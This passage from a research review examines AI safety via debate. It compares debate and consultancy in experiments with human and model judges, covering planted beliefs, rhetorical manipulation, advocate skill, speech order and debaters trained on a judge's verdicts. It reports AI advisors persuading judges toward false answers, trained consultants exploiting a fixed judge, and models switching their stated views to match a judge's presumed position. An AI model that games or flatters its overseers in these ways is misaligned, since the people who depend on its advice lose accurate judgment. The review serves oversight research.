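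### Stories that the judge cannot read

The earliest tests found no gain from debate. In *Single-turn debate does not help humans answer hard reading-comprehension questions* (2022), Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues asked people who knew a long story to write one argument for the correct answer to a question and one for a wrong answer. Judges who had not read the whole story then chose between the two answers. The arguments did not make the judges more accurate, but passages people had selected from the story did. A follow-up the same year added a second turn of counter-arguments, and judges did about equally well with and without the arguments.

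Michael and colleagues had more success with questions of the same type. With skilled human debaters, judges who saw only the quoted passages were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% of the time after a consultancy, which correspond to a discrimination of 0.68 and 0.48. This is compatible with the earlier null results because Parrish and colleagues compared two arguments with none, while Michael and colleagues compared two advisors with one. A single advisor who is wrong half the time may be worse than no advisor. Debate stopped being effective when GPT-4 replaced the human debaters.

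A year later, Khan and colleagues found a large effect using model debaters. Human judges answered 60% of the questions correctly without help and 88% after reading a debate. Model judges improved from 48%, which is no better than guessing between two answers, to 76%.

The researchers also tried making the advisors more persuasive. For each turn, a model wrote several candidate arguments, and the researchers kept the one that a judge model found most convincing. Judges of debates became more accurate as the debaters became more persuasive, even though this selection was available to both the honest and dishonest sides. Judges with a lone consultant became less accurate as the consultant became more persuasive because, as Recchia and colleagues summarise the result, they agreed with the consultant more often. The added persuasiveness must therefore have increased agreement with false answers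 more than with true ones.

This is probably the most encouraging result for debate in the early literature, but it is less clear that refutation produced it. Khan and colleagues found that accuracy did not rise with the number of rounds, although debaters write the first round simultaneously and so can't refute each other until the second. Judges who saw only the debaters' quotations also did better than those who saw the arguments too. Kenton and colleagues conclude that pointing out flaws in the other side's case may give a debater no advantage on these questions, and that the tool for verifying quotations probably contributes more than the argumentation.

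If so, the second debater helps mainly by quoting passages that a lone consultant would have left out, as Milgrom and Roberts predicted for parties who can prove what they know. This effect gives much less support to the idea that lies are hard to defend under questioning. It also depends on a checker that certifies each quotation, and nobody has an equivalent checker for the steps of an argument that the judge cannot follow.

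### When the judge sees the same material

Kenton and colleagues (2024) tested whether the advantage extends beyond hidden stories. They used nine tasks with 128 questions each. Three gave the advisors an article that the judge could not see. Five had no hidden text and covered general knowledge, mathematics, logic, common misconceptions and graduate-level science. One combined text with images. Gemini 1.5 Pro did all the arguing in the main experiments, and the judges were Gemma 7B, GPT-3.5, Gemini 1.0 Pro and Gemini 1.5 Pro.

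Debate led to more accurate verdicts than assigned consultancy in every type of task. The comparison with an unaided judge was less favourable. Where there was a hidden article, debate helped every judge except Gemma 7B, the weakest, but every judge did better still when simply handed the article. On the five text tasks with nothing hidden, the results depended on the judge:

| Judge | Debate compared with answering unaided |
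|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | Worse |
| GPT-3.5 | Better (p = 0.037) |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | No significant difference (p = 0.1) |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, same model as the debaters | Worse |

Kenton and colleagues consider the two middle rows the most relevant to oversight, since Gemma 7B was likely too weak to follow the arguments and Gemini 1.5 Pro was no weaker than the debaters. Those rows show a small benefit or none. Kenton and colleagues suspect that models tuned to answer questions directly are unused to judging debates, and that some training in judging might help.

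Using three rounds instead of one made no significant difference, nor did letting the second speaker read the first speaker's new argument before replying. Choosing the most persuasive of four drafts made Gemini 1.5 Pro a stronger debater, measured by how often it won, but did not make the judge much more accurate. Across all the models tested as debaters, stronger ones led to slightly better verdicts, mostly on the tasks with hidden articles.

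They examined 24 debates in which the strongest judge, Gemini 1.5 Pro, chose the wrong answer, and the results suggest one reason why refutation adds so little. Twelve of the debates came from a logic task in which each question gives a set of axioms and asks what follows from them. The judge made a logical error in 11 of these 12. The honest debater had often identified the flaw in the other side's argument, but the judge failed to use this information, so a more honest or diligent opponent would not have helped much. The other 12 debates came from a set of questions about common misconceptions. Six of those questions were ambiguous, and the dishonest debater won by choosing a reading that suited its answer.

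### People who begin with an opinion

The judges in the story experiments had no reason to care which answer was right, but people who supervise an AI system will often have views of their own. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) tested judges on COVID-19, a subject on which people hold strong views. In the study, 68 people, half with mainstream views about COVID-19 and half with sceptical views, judged 121 factual claims about the disease. GPT-4o played the debaters and the consultant, and could cite reference sources in both roles. Each judge could ask questions during the three rounds and gave a verdict before and after them.

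Each protocol had 448 sessions. Judges' accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% with debate and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% with consultancy. Most of the difference came from judges with mainstream views, whose final accuracy was 71.1% after debate and about 56% after consultancy. Sceptical judges improved under both protocols, to 69.0% with debate and 64.3% with consultancy, a difference that was not statistically significant.

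Their breakdown of the consultancies shows that judges sided with the consultant in 84% of sessions when the consultant was right and 63% when the consultant was wrong. These rates give a persuadability of about 0.73 and a discrimination of 0.21. In the debates, persuadability was 0.5, as it must be with two answers, and discrimination was 0.40. Adding an opponent therefore made judges less likely to side with any one advisor and nearly doubled their ability to tell true advice from false. The estimate is less precise than 896 sessions might suggest, because the same 68 people supplied all of them.

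Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, studied subjects on which people have weaker opinions. They wrote 100 pairs of statements about ten scientific and technological developments, each pair with one true and one false statement. Each pair depended on a more general belief. For instance, someone who thinks reliable supersonic aircraft have never existed will probably also believe that American policy in the 1970s only supported exploratory research into supersonic travel. In fact, the United States banned supersonic passenger flights, which held back an existing market.

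Claude Opus 4.5 argued for both sides, in three rounds of at most 100 words per debater. It had no documents that the human judges could not see, so its advantage over them came from what it already knew. The researchers recruited judges so that about half held the correct general belief and half the mistaken one. Each person judged one question, before and after reading the arguments.

Among 92 people who read a debate, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% (p = 0.028 after correction for multiple tests). Among 80 who questioned a consultant, it went from 51.3% to 48.8%. Yet average confidence rose more in the consultant group, by 16 points on a 100-point scale, compared with about 10 points after a debate.

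These results are weaker evidence that an opponent helps judges than they first appear. The debate group began ten points lower, so it had more mistakes to correct. Carro and colleagues report a significant rise under debate and no significant change under consultancy, but they do not report a test comparing the two for human judges. A rough calculation from their figures puts the final gap at 9 points, with a 95% confidence interval from about −6 to +24. People in the consultancy group could also ask questions, while those in the debate group read a finished transcript. That probably matters little, since Khan and colleagues found hardly any difference between consultancies with and without questions. Finally, Carro and colleagues wrote the statements themselves, and no domain expert checked them.

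Other participants were asked about a related claim from the same general topic instead of the one debated, and 58.4% answered correctly, which was not significantly better than chance. The debates may have changed what people thought about the wider topic, but the experiment was too small to establish this.

How judges changed their minds is more informative than their final accuracy. Both studies report enough data to calculate how many judges abandoned a correct answer and how many corrected a wrong one.

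| | Began right, ended wrong | Began wrong, ended right |
|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues, consultancy | 31% | 46% |
| Rahman and colleagues, debate | 15% | 45% |
| Carro and colleagues, consultancy | 44% | 41% |
| Carro and colleagues, debate | 11% | 35% |

In both studies, adding an opponent made judges much less likely to abandon correct answers, with little or no drop in how often they corrected wrong ones. A consultant arguing for the truth could already correct many mistaken judges, but when the consultant argued for a wrong answer, nobody was there to defend the judge's correct one. The opponent therefore reduced mainly harmful persuasion, which is what separating the roles with an opponent should achieve.

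### A model judge with a planted belief

Carro and colleagues repeated the experiment with model judges, and the earlier pattern did not hold. Models can usually answer the questions correctly without advice. When Claude Sonnet 4 was not prompted about its views, its accuracy fell from about 85% before any advice to 76.6% after a consultancy and 79.0% after a debate, though the fall after debate was not quite significant. Adding an opponent therefore limited the harm only slightly.

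To create mistaken judges, the researchers told the model in its instructions which general belief to hold. Half of the judges received the correct belief and half the false one.

| Claude Sonnet 4's planted belief | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Right to wrong | Wrong to right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, consultancy | 92.0% | 75.0% | 20.5% | 3.5% |
| Mistaken, consultancy | 11.0% | 21.0% | 8.0% | 18.0% |
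| Correct, debate | 91.4% | 93.4% | 4.0% | 6.1% |
| Mistaken, debate | 13.1% | 8.1% | 11.6% | 6.6% |

The last two columns give shares of all the judgments in each row. Adding an opponent reduced how often the judge changed its answer, from 25% of cases under consultancy to 14% under debate. But overall accuracy was 48.0% after consultancy and 50.8% after debate, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Discrimination was −0.04 under consultancy and 0.02 under debate, so in both conditions the judge followed false arguments about as often as true ones.

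The consultancy figures look like deference. If judges sometimes adopted the consultant's answer regardless of the arguments, their accuracy would move towards 50%, because the consultant is right half the time. Judges with a correct belief would finish at 75% if they deferred in 40% of cases, and judges with a mistaken belief would finish at 21% if they deferred in 26%. These are the accuracies in the table. The ten-point improvement among mistaken judges therefore need not mean that they learned anything. False advice may have swayed them as readily as true advice, and their accuracy would still have risen because few of their answers were correct to begin with.

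Debate removed most of that deference, but the judge still did not weigh the arguments on their merits. With an argument on each side, it could nearly always find one that agreed with its instructions. The planted belief separated the correct and mistaken groups by 78 points before the debate and by 85 points afterwards. If the judge had learned from the arguments, the mistaken group would have moved up towards the correct one.

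The better-supported finding is that adding an opponent made this judge harder to move in either direction. The evidence is too weak to conclude that debate entrenched the planted beliefs. Neither the two-point rise nor the five-point fall under debate is statistically significant, whereas both consultancy shifts are. The opposing shifts under debate did reach significance, before correction for multiple tests, when the researchers asked about a related claim, and they recurred in the panel experiments.

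Among Claude Sonnet 4 judges that began with the right answer, debate reduced the share that lost it from 28% to 15%, which resembles the protection that human judges received. But debate also reduced the share of initially mistaken Claude judges that found the right answer, from 22% to 13%, a drop that did not occur among human judges.

The instructions may partly explain this. The judge had to answer authentically from its assigned perspective, but also revise that perspective if the debate gave strong enough reasons. Carro and colleagues acknowledge that a model might treat these instructions as conflicting. A judge that kept a false belief may therefore have been following its assigned role. Human judges with mistaken beliefs were not playing a role, and their result rose from 20.0% to 44.4%, although this change was not significant after correction.

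The equal mix of correct and mistaken beliefs also obscures a practical difference between the protocols. If nine-tenths of the judges held the correct belief and each group behaved as in the table, accuracy would be about 70% after consultancy and 85% after debate. Judges would have scored about 84% before reading the debate, so debate would look much better mainly because it changed their judgments little.

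Other model judges responded differently to debate. With planted beliefs, Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy rose from 50.3% to 60.1% overall, and from 3.5% to 20.2% when the belief was mistaken. GPT-4o's overall accuracy rose from 53.8% to 60.9%. GPT-5.2 behaved more like Claude. Its accuracy rose from 86.4% to 99.5% when the planted belief was correct, but fell from 16.7% to 5.6% when it was mistaken. Without planted beliefs, GPT-5.2 was the only judge to improve significantly, from 84.8% to 90.4%. The researchers ran consultancies only with Claude Sonnet 4, so their finding that debate does not beat consultancy for model judges rests on one model. The results for the other models show only that debate can help or harm compared with no advice.

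Three small open models did worse. Without planted beliefs, Gemma-3-4B's accuracy fell from 72.3% to 47.5% after debate, and Llama-3.1-8B's fell from 74.4% to 62.8%, though only Gemma's loss was significant. The order of the arguments explains much of the drop. Llama mostly agreed with whichever side came first, so it was right 83.3% of the time when the correct side came first and 42.4% when it came second.

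Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it gives the judge missing information, and less when the judge must revise a belief. This would explain why Khan's model judges gained so much from debates about stories they could not read, and why Claude Sonnet 4 gained nothing from debates about facts it had probably seen in training. It would also fit the human results, since most participants knew little about topics such as mirror life. But people and models differ in many other ways, so the experiment cannot isolate the effect of prior knowledge.

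### Is a consultant who is wrong half the time a fair baseline?

Most of the evidence for adding an opponent comes from experiments in which debate beats assigned consultancy, a comparison Roger considers too easy. Kenton and colleagues concede that assigning the consultant's side fifty-fifty probably makes consultancy a weak baseline. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues also criticise its use as a benchmark, and propose their agent score difference instead.

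The assigned design is a better measurement than this criticism suggests, because its accuracy figures depend only on how well judges distinguish good advice from bad. If judges in an assigned consultancy are right 60% of the time, they can barely tell the two apart. But that figure does not predict how well people would do with a consultant that usually tells the truth.

In the COVID-19 study, debate's ten-point lead over consultancy depends on how often the consultant was right. Judges followed 84% of the consultant's true advice and 63% of its false advice. If those rates held, consultancy would match debate's 70.1% accuracy once the consultant was right about 70% of the time. At 90%, consultancy would lead by roughly nine points, even though the judges would be no better at recognising errors and would still accept most of the consultant's false answers.

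Open protocols address the objection because the advisor chooses which answer to defend. In Kenton and colleagues' 2024 experiments, Gemini 1.5 Pro chose the correct answer on 88% of the questions with hidden articles, 84% of the text questions without hidden articles and 71% of the questions with images. In open consultancy, judges were about equally convinced whether the consultant's answer was right or wrong, so most of their accuracy came from the consultant's knowledge.

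Open debate made judges somewhat less likely to follow the stronger model's choice when it was right and much less likely when it was wrong. Persuasion therefore fell selectively, as it did among human judges. Yet on the tasks with hidden articles, judges were less accurate overall in open debate than in open consultancy. On the other tasks, the strongest judge was about equally accurate in both, while the weaker judges were less accurate in open debate.

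The reason is arithmetical. Suppose a share p of the model's choices is correct, and an opponent reduces the judge's rate of following correct choices by a and wrong ones by b. Accuracy then changes by

(1 − p)b − pa.

Accuracy improves only if the reduction on wrong choices is more than seven times the reduction on correct ones when p = 0.88, or more than about two and a half times when p = 0.71. An opponent can therefore be good at exposing errors and still lower accuracy when errors are rare. Someone who wants the best answer today might prefer to trust the consultant, but debate is usually the better choice for training a model because endorsed mistakes do harm there.

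Judges made more errors when an open consultant chose a wrong answer than when researchers assigned one. Kenton and colleagues attribute this to question difficulty, because the questions a strong model gets wrong tend to be harder than average for everyone. Assigned consultancy may therefore overstate how often advisors are wrong and understate how convincing their real mistakes are.

Recchia and colleagues tested a similar situation with people. They gave 192 participants four two-answer questions, one each on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Participants could question a chatbot that they knew was right most of the time. Its direct answers were correct on three of the four questions. Half of the participants first read two model-written arguments, one for each answer. This is a weak form of debate, because neither argument responds to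 the other.

The opposing argument made people more resistant to the chatbot. On average, people who had not read the two arguments shifted towards its answer by enough to take someone from 50% to 83% confidence, compared with 50% to 74% for those who had. Participants' final accuracy was 69% without the arguments and 73% with them, a difference that was not statistically significant in the planned tests. The arguments also did not significantly widen the gap between how far people moved towards correct answers and how far they moved towards wrong ones. In an analysis that the researchers had not planned in advance, people who had read both arguments were more accurate when the chatbot was wrong, with no matching loss when it was right.

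Neither group did better than the chatbot alone, which scored 75%. Participants who had never seen the opposing arguments did significantly worse than they would have by accepting the chatbot's answers. Comparing only debate and consultancy would not have revealed this, because both protocols could improve on people working alone without improving on the advisor they were supposed to oversee.

In a second study, Recchia and colleagues gave people a model's answer to each question and about 20 minutes to do research online. Some also received a list of points to check, written by the same model. Accuracy was 73% with the list and 74% without it. The list evidently did not make the model's mistakes easier to find, even though experts judged that at least one of its suggestions was likely to point a non-expert in the right direction.

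A better baseline would keep both arguments and remove only the exchange between them. Arnesen and colleagues did this with double consultancy, where the judge hears a separate case for each answer. According to Recchia and colleagues, it was the strongest baseline in that work. If debate only matches double consultancy, the benefit comes from hearing both sides, and the debaters' replies add nothing. The finding that one round of debate works as well as three also suggests this.

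Roger's version of open consultancy, in which the consultant trains on the judge's verdicts, would be a harder test. None of the studies compared in detail here includes such a consultant. Most of their model advisors had training that favours honesty, which may have made them unusually poor at defending a false answer.

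## Rhetoric and skill that sway judges despite an opponent

In most of the experiments described so far, one model argued both sides under the same instructions, so neither side had much of an advantage in style. Such experiments cannot show whether judges respond more to refutation than to style. To test this, researchers have to give one side better rhetoric or a better advocate and see whether the verdict changes.

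### How current systems persuade when nobody replies

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, measured how far AI systems and people could shift opinions in text conversations. In three of their four experiments, participants rated their agreement with a UK policy position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. Championship debaters, who had chosen the topics and spent about eight hours preparing, moved opinions 8.3 points more than an unrelated chat did. AI systems moved opinions 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

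The AI's advantage seems to come from volume. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When the researchers held the AI to human length and speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and it no longer beat the debaters, who had by then practised against it (a difference of 0.0 points, 95% CI −1.7 to 1.6). Across the 13 groups compared, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect, while the number of accurate claims accounted for 75%. Participants' sense that a partner had made things up hardly varied with the share of claims that were false (r = 0.05). *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) summarises earlier work that similarly found factual richness mattered more than personalisation or model size.

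Hackenburg and colleagues tested conversations rather than judged debates, so nobody argued the other side, and the policy positions had no correct answer. They also did not vary the number of claims separately from length and speed. Still, their findings suggest a problem for debate. A word limit can stop one side from writing more, but a false claim can still take fewer words to make than to refute. If speeches are limited to 150 words, a claim takes 10 and a refutation takes 30, one debater can make 15 claims and the other can refute only five. A judge who counts surviving claims will be impressed by the remaining ten. One refutation would be enough for a judge who followed the 2018 rule, by which a single exposed falsehood should lose the debate, so the opponent's value depends on how the judge decides.

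### Detective debates with one side manipulated

Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, added rhetoric to debates that had an opponent. They used four detective stories with known solutions. In each debate, one model accused the culprit and another accused the innocent suspect whom the story's readers had most often blamed. Both sides set out some facts, then argued, then rebutted. They could interpret the evidence differently but could not invent any. In one story, a necklace thief wears pointed heels that leave marks in the carpet, while an innocent colonel wears a suit with conveniently large pockets. The judges read only the six speeches.

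The researchers chose four interventions, each aimed at a known weakness in human judgment:

- anchoring, where people give too much weight to what they heard first
- verbosity, where they take length for quality
- fallacies, where they overlook flawed reasoning
- jargon, where they take technical language for expertise

The researchers applied each intervention to the true side in some debates and to the false side in others, with two versions of each. With four stories, four interventions and one unmanipulated debate per story, this gives 4 × (1 + 4 × 2 × 2) = 68 debates. The analysis covers 369 participants, who each judged one debate and earned a bonus if they sided with the debater who accused the actual culprit.

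To separate the pull of the rhetoric from the pull of the truth, Liu and colleagues used a regression with a signed predictor. They called the first speaker side A and the second side B. For each participant, X is +1 if side A had the manipulation, −1 if side B had it and 0 if neither did. The model is

log-odds(judge picks A) = α + βX.

A positive β means that a side wins more verdicts when it has the manipulation than when its opponent does. Since the manipulated side was right about as often as it was wrong, β does not reflect correctness. The estimates were α = 0.448 and β = 0.366, which correspond to side A winning 69.3% of verdicts when it had the manipulation and 52.0% when side B had it. The reported shift of 8.6 percentage points towards the manipulated side (95% CI 2.9 to 14.2, p = 0.002) is half of that gap.

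| Intervention | Participants | Shift towards manipulated side (points) | 95% CI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | 74 | 9.2 | −2.4 to 20.4 |
| Fallacies | 76 | 7.1 | −3.9 to 18.0 |
| Jargon | 75 | 7.2 | −3.9 to 17.8 |
| Verbosity | 72 | 11.1 | −0.8 to 22.3 |
| All four pooled | 297, plus 72 unmanipulated | 8.6 | 2.9 to 14.2 |

No single intervention reached significance because each estimate rests on about a quarter of the manipulated verdicts. This roughly doubles the standard error, to between 5 and 6 points, which makes an effect of 7 to 11 points hard to distinguish from zero. The four estimates are close enough that the effects may all be the same size (p = 0.956 for a difference). The data don't support the conclusion that verbosity is the most dangerous of the four or that jargon is harmless.

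The regression also makes the pooled result look tidier than it is. It assumes that a manipulation helps sides A and B equally, which implies that A should win 61% of unmanipulated debates. A won 70.8% of them, slightly more than the 66.9% it won when it had the manipulation. A's share changed noticeably only when B had it, falling to 49.7%. Only 72 people judged unmanipulated debates, so this pattern may be chance. Still, the evidence that rhetoric beats plain speech is weaker than the evidence that it matters which side uses it.

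Before recruiting anyone, the researchers tested the manipulated debates on six model judges. They kept a debate if at least one model changed its verdict towards the manipulated side and none changed the other way, and otherwise generated it again. The 8.6 points therefore estimate the effect of rhetoric that had already swayed at least one model judge, and ordinary jargon or padding might have less effect. The screening may also have let through arguments that were simply better, and the verbose versions differed in more than style because they included an extra supporting reason. But an advisor trained on a judge's verdicts goes through a similar selection many times, so a screened sample may be more relevant to that case than an unscreened one.

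Judges were right only about 52% of the time overall, and about as often without manipulation as with it. The published totals imply that they sided with the manipulated debater in roughly 60% of debates when that debater was right and 57% when it was wrong, a discrimination of about 0.03. The debates evidently gave judges almost no help in finding the culprit, perhaps because the innocent suspects were so plausible. Rhetoric has the most effect when a judge is undecided. If the true side would otherwise have won 90% of the time, the same push in log-odds against it would have lowered its win rate by about 4 percentage points.

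The opponent in this study was also unusually passive, because the researchers rewrote only the manipulated side's arguments and rebuttals and left the other side's speeches unchanged from the unmanipulated debate. The opponent answered the substance of the case but had no chance to point out fallacies or explain the jargon. The study is therefore good evidence that an opponent's presence alone does not neutralise rhetoric, but it did not test how well an opponent could counter that rhetoric by responding to it.

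There is only weak evidence that alerting the judge helps. Of the 297 people who read a manipulated debate, the 88 who later identified the manipulated side had sided with it 48% of the time, compared with 63% for the rest (p = 0.014). But the researchers asked about manipulation only after the verdict, and people who had just rejected a debater may have been quicker to call that debater biased. Those who identified the manipulated side were also no better at finding the culprit (52% against 51%). That would be expected if honest and dishonest debaters use rhetoric equally often, because a judge who discounts rhetoric would then reject as many true answers as false ones. Knowing about the particular bias beforehand did not protect people either.

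### Stronger advocates before model judges

Skill is harder to assess than rhetoric because a good advocate may deserve to win. In *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, Suttle and Lillis (2026) studied the effect of skill using appellate cases that had split the real judges, five each from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland. Four models of differing ability, GPT-4o, GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, each wrote several arguments for both parties in every case. For each trial, the researchers picked a random case and one argument for each party, written by different advocates, and shuffled the order. They gave the same material to 20 judge configurations, which varied in size, developer and amount of reasoning.

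Because every advocate was equally likely to appear on either side, a judge who decided purely on the merits of the case would let each win about half the time. If two advocates win m₁ and m₂ of their n meetings, the departure from an even split is

|m₁ − m₂| / 2n,

which is 0.25 when one of them wins 75%. Averaged over all pairs, stronger advocates won between 58% and 71% of the time, depending on the judge. When the strongest advocate met the weakest, its win rate ranged from 63% to over 90%. The large closed models were the steadiest judges, at about 60% to 63%, while the large open ones, from DeepSeek and Qwen, were at about 64% to 70%.

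The lower figures somewhat overstate the effect. The formula counts any departure from an even split as influence, so with about 100 trials per pair, a judge choosing at random would appear to favour the "stronger" advocate 54% of the time. A low score is also not enough to recommend a judge, because a judge may look immune to advocacy when it cannot follow the arguments and falls back on order or chance. Suttle and Lillis raise this problem and report that it may be true of some of their models.

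The skill effect is a fault if the stronger advocate wins only by presenting the same points more attractively. If it wins by finding a legal point that the other missed, the judge learns something and ought to be moved. The researchers tried to separate these explanations by sometimes giving advocates a summary of what counsel had argued in the real case. If missing points explained the gap, the summary should have helped the weaker advocates catch up. For all ten large judge configurations, the average effect changed by less than three percentage points. This suggests that presentation matters a good deal, although a strong advocate may also develop a shared point into a better legal argument.

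Split decisions have no agreed answer, so nobody can say which of these verdicts were wrong. When the correct answers are known, researchers can test directly whether extra skill does harm. It is harmless or useful if it raises the true side's win rate at least as much as the false side's. Khan and colleagues' more persuasive debaters met that standard on the story questions, since accuracy rose as they improved. A litigant could still object to a court where the outcome depends on who got the better advocate, even if both outcomes were legally defensible. For AI oversight, that unfairness matters less than whether skill helps false claims more than true ones.

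Giving both roles to the same model removes most of the difference in general skill, but a difference can remain if the roles require different abilities. For example, a model might be better at writing a plausible solution than at finding the mistake in one.

### The judge's own views and the order of speeches

Debaters also differ in whether they believe what they are saying. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) studied this in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, before their work on planted beliefs. They asked four models for their views on 300 subjective questions, mostly moral dilemmas, such as whether a personal trainer should claim more certifications than he holds. They asked each question several times in different words and kept the 145 on which all four models were consistent. The models then debated one another, arguing both for and against their measured views, with Claude 3.5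 Haiku as the judge.

All four were more persuasive when they argued for what they believed. Carro and colleagues take this as evidence that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. But the judge may have shared the debaters' views. In debates on the same question, the judge chose the same answer about 85% of the time, whoever was arguing, and the researchers infer that its prior beliefs played a substantial part. Most models presumably agree that the trainer should not lie about his certifications, so a debater that argues for its own view on such a question is also arguing for the judge's.

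The researchers had GPT-5 compare individual arguments without telling it what their writers believed. It rated those written against the writer's own view as clearer, more relevant and better supported by evidence. The side with the higher-rated arguments therefore tended to lose. This counts against the idea that polish decides everything, at least for this judge. It doesn't show that refutation decided the debates, because the judge's existing opinion could have had the same effect.

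The models also often abandoned their own views and defended the judge's presumed position when the researchers described a judge who was likely to disagree with them. They rarely switched when they had no information about the judge. Having an opponent did not reliably reduce this switching. Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash switched more often in consultancy, but the two OpenAI models switched more often in debate. In an open protocol, a model may therefore start with an advantage because it has picked the side that the judge already favours.

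Speaking second also gave debaters a large advantage. In debates with sequential turns, the second speaker gets an extra chance to attack and has the last word, and won significantly more than half of the time in five of the six pairings. When debaters write at the same time, researchers can show the judge both orders and average the verdicts, but they can't reorder alternating speeches because the replies would no longer make sense.

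Liu and colleagues report the opposite pattern in people. Their judges were right 63% of the time when the true side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. However, the order was fixed for each story, with the true side speaking first in two stories and second in the other two, so it is difficult to separate the effect of order from differences between the stories. The model judges used for screening chose the first speaker in only 9 of 24 verdicts on the unmanipulated debates, so the opening speeches did not always prevail. Together with the small Llama judge that mostly agreed with whoever came first, these results suggest that order effects depend on the judge, so a designer cannot correct for them by giving one speaker a fixed handicap.

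### What an equally skilled opponent can cancel

A simple model helps to sort these influences. Suppose that

log-odds(true side wins) = m + r_T − r_F + b.

Here m is the strength of the evidence as the judge understands it, r_T and r_F are the push the true and false sides get from rhetoric and skill, and b is any advantage the true side gets from its place in the order or the judge's prior opinion. If m is 0.85 and the other terms are zero, the true side wins 70% of debates. A push as large as Liu and colleagues estimated would raise this to 77% if only the true side had it and lower it to 62% if only the false side did. If both sides had it, the pushes would cancel and the true side would again win 70%.

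By this reasoning, an equally skilled opponent should cancel the effects of general fluency, confidence, technical language and volume of argument, if both sides can use them and they work equally well for either answer. None of the studies above tested this directly, since the detective debates never had rhetoric on both sides. The closest evidence is Khan and colleagues' result, where both sides had the more persuasive drafts, though their judges could also rely on verified quotations.

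An opponent cannot cancel b by matching the other side's skill. Reversing the order of the speeches can correct for part of b, but the judge's prior opinion remains in either order. The opponent can overcome that opinion only by increasing m, which means supplying evidence that the judge understands and accepts. Even this sometimes fails, as it did with the judge in Kenton and colleagues' logic debates.

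Rhetoric can also do harm when both sides use it equally well, because speeches are short and words used to sound authoritative leave less room for evidence. If this halved m in the example, the true side would win only 60% of debates.

The most serious case is rhetoric that helps false claims more than true ones. A debater who can invent facts can choose whichever claims the judge will find most appealing, while an honest debater is limited to what is true. If false claims persuade as well as true ones, as they did in the conversations that Hackenburg and colleagues studied, and if refuting them takes longer than making them, r_F can exceed r_T even when both debaters are copies of the same model. The detective debates could not reveal this advantage because their rules forbade invented facts. Checked quotations limit it in the story debates, but on most questions the opponent would have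 to expose each invention to a judge who may not be able to verify either side's claims.

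## What happens when debaters are trained to win

Few of the advisors described so far had practised against the judge they had to convince. Khan and colleagues came closest when they kept whichever drafts a judge model found most persuasive. Training goes further because it changes the model, and over many thousands of verdicts an advisor can find weaknesses in a judge that comparing a few drafts would miss. A critic might stop the proposer from exploiting those weaknesses, but it might also learn to exploit them, and the judge would then still make mistakes, but in the critic's favour.

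### Debaters trained on hidden stories

*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* reported the first clearly positive result in 2024, after an attempt the year before had produced no significant gain. Arnesen and colleagues started with Llama 3 8B, a small open model, and trained it to imitate transcripts of human and GPT-4 debaters. The model then debated copies of itself on questions about stories that the judge could not read. One copy defended the right answer and the other defended the most tempting wrong one. Whenever it was the turn of the debater being trained, the model wrote two alternative speeches, and the debate continued separately from each. A speech's score was the judge's average confidence in the speaker's side at the end, and training made the higher-scoring speech more likely.

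The researchers tuned GPT-4-Turbo on human verdicts, then kept it fixed as the judge. Without that tuning, it agreed with consultants 72% of the time, which would have made consultancy too weak a baseline.

The model won an estimated 31% of its debates against other saved versions of itself before this self-play and 67% afterwards. The judge's accuracy rose by 4 percentage points (p < 10⁻⁶), although nobody had rewarded the debaters for making the judge accurate.

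Arnesen and colleagues also trained a lone consultant against the same judge. The judge sided with it 36% of the time before training and 50% afterwards, but was no more accurate. Accuracy averaged 68% across all versions of the consultant, which corresponds to a gap of 36 points between how often the judge followed true advice and how often it followed false advice. If that gap was the same before and after training, the judge went from following 54% of true advice and 18% of false advice to following 68% and 32%. Both rates rose by 14 points, which would mean that training taught the consultant only to persuade.

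The speeches changed in ways that fit this reading. Trained debaters quoted 96% more words from the story than untrained ones. Trained consultants quoted 70% fewer, although this figure varied a lot, and 98% of the quotations in their second speech had already appeared in their first. When Arnesen and colleagues replaced the judge with an untrained GPT-4o, the debaters' win rates had a correlation of 0.98 with the original ones. For consultants the correlation was only 0.51, so much of what they had learned worked mainly on the judge they had trained against.

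An opponent therefore seems to have discouraged empty persuasion during training. There is much less evidence that refutation was responsible.

| What the judge sees | Accuracy, averaged over training |
|---|---|
| One consultant | 68% |
| Two consultants in separate hearings, scores averaged | 72% |
| Two consultants side by side, neither replying to the other | 75% |
| Debate | 77% |

Judges are nine points more accurate with debate than with consultancy, and seven of those points appear when they read two opposing cases side by side, without replies. The other two may not come from replies either, because the model that wrote the side-by-side cases was trained as a lone consultant and quoted less than the debaters did. Judges were also just as accurate after one-round debates, in which neither side has seen the other's speech. The most likely explanation is that debaters learn to bring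 evidence because an unsupported assertion looks weak beside a well-documented one.

The researchers assigned the answers, so training could change how the model argued but not what it concluded. A developer who uses a judge's verdicts as rewards cares mostly about the conclusions.

### A proposer that has to find the answer

Kenton and colleagues (2026), at Google DeepMind, trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model to produce its own answers to competition mathematics problems. A program can check the final answers to these problems, so the researchers could measure accuracy without revealing it to the model during training. The judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, stayed frozen throughout and could solve about 67% of the held-out problems by itself. The model in training was at first slightly worse than the judge at solving problems but soon overtook it.

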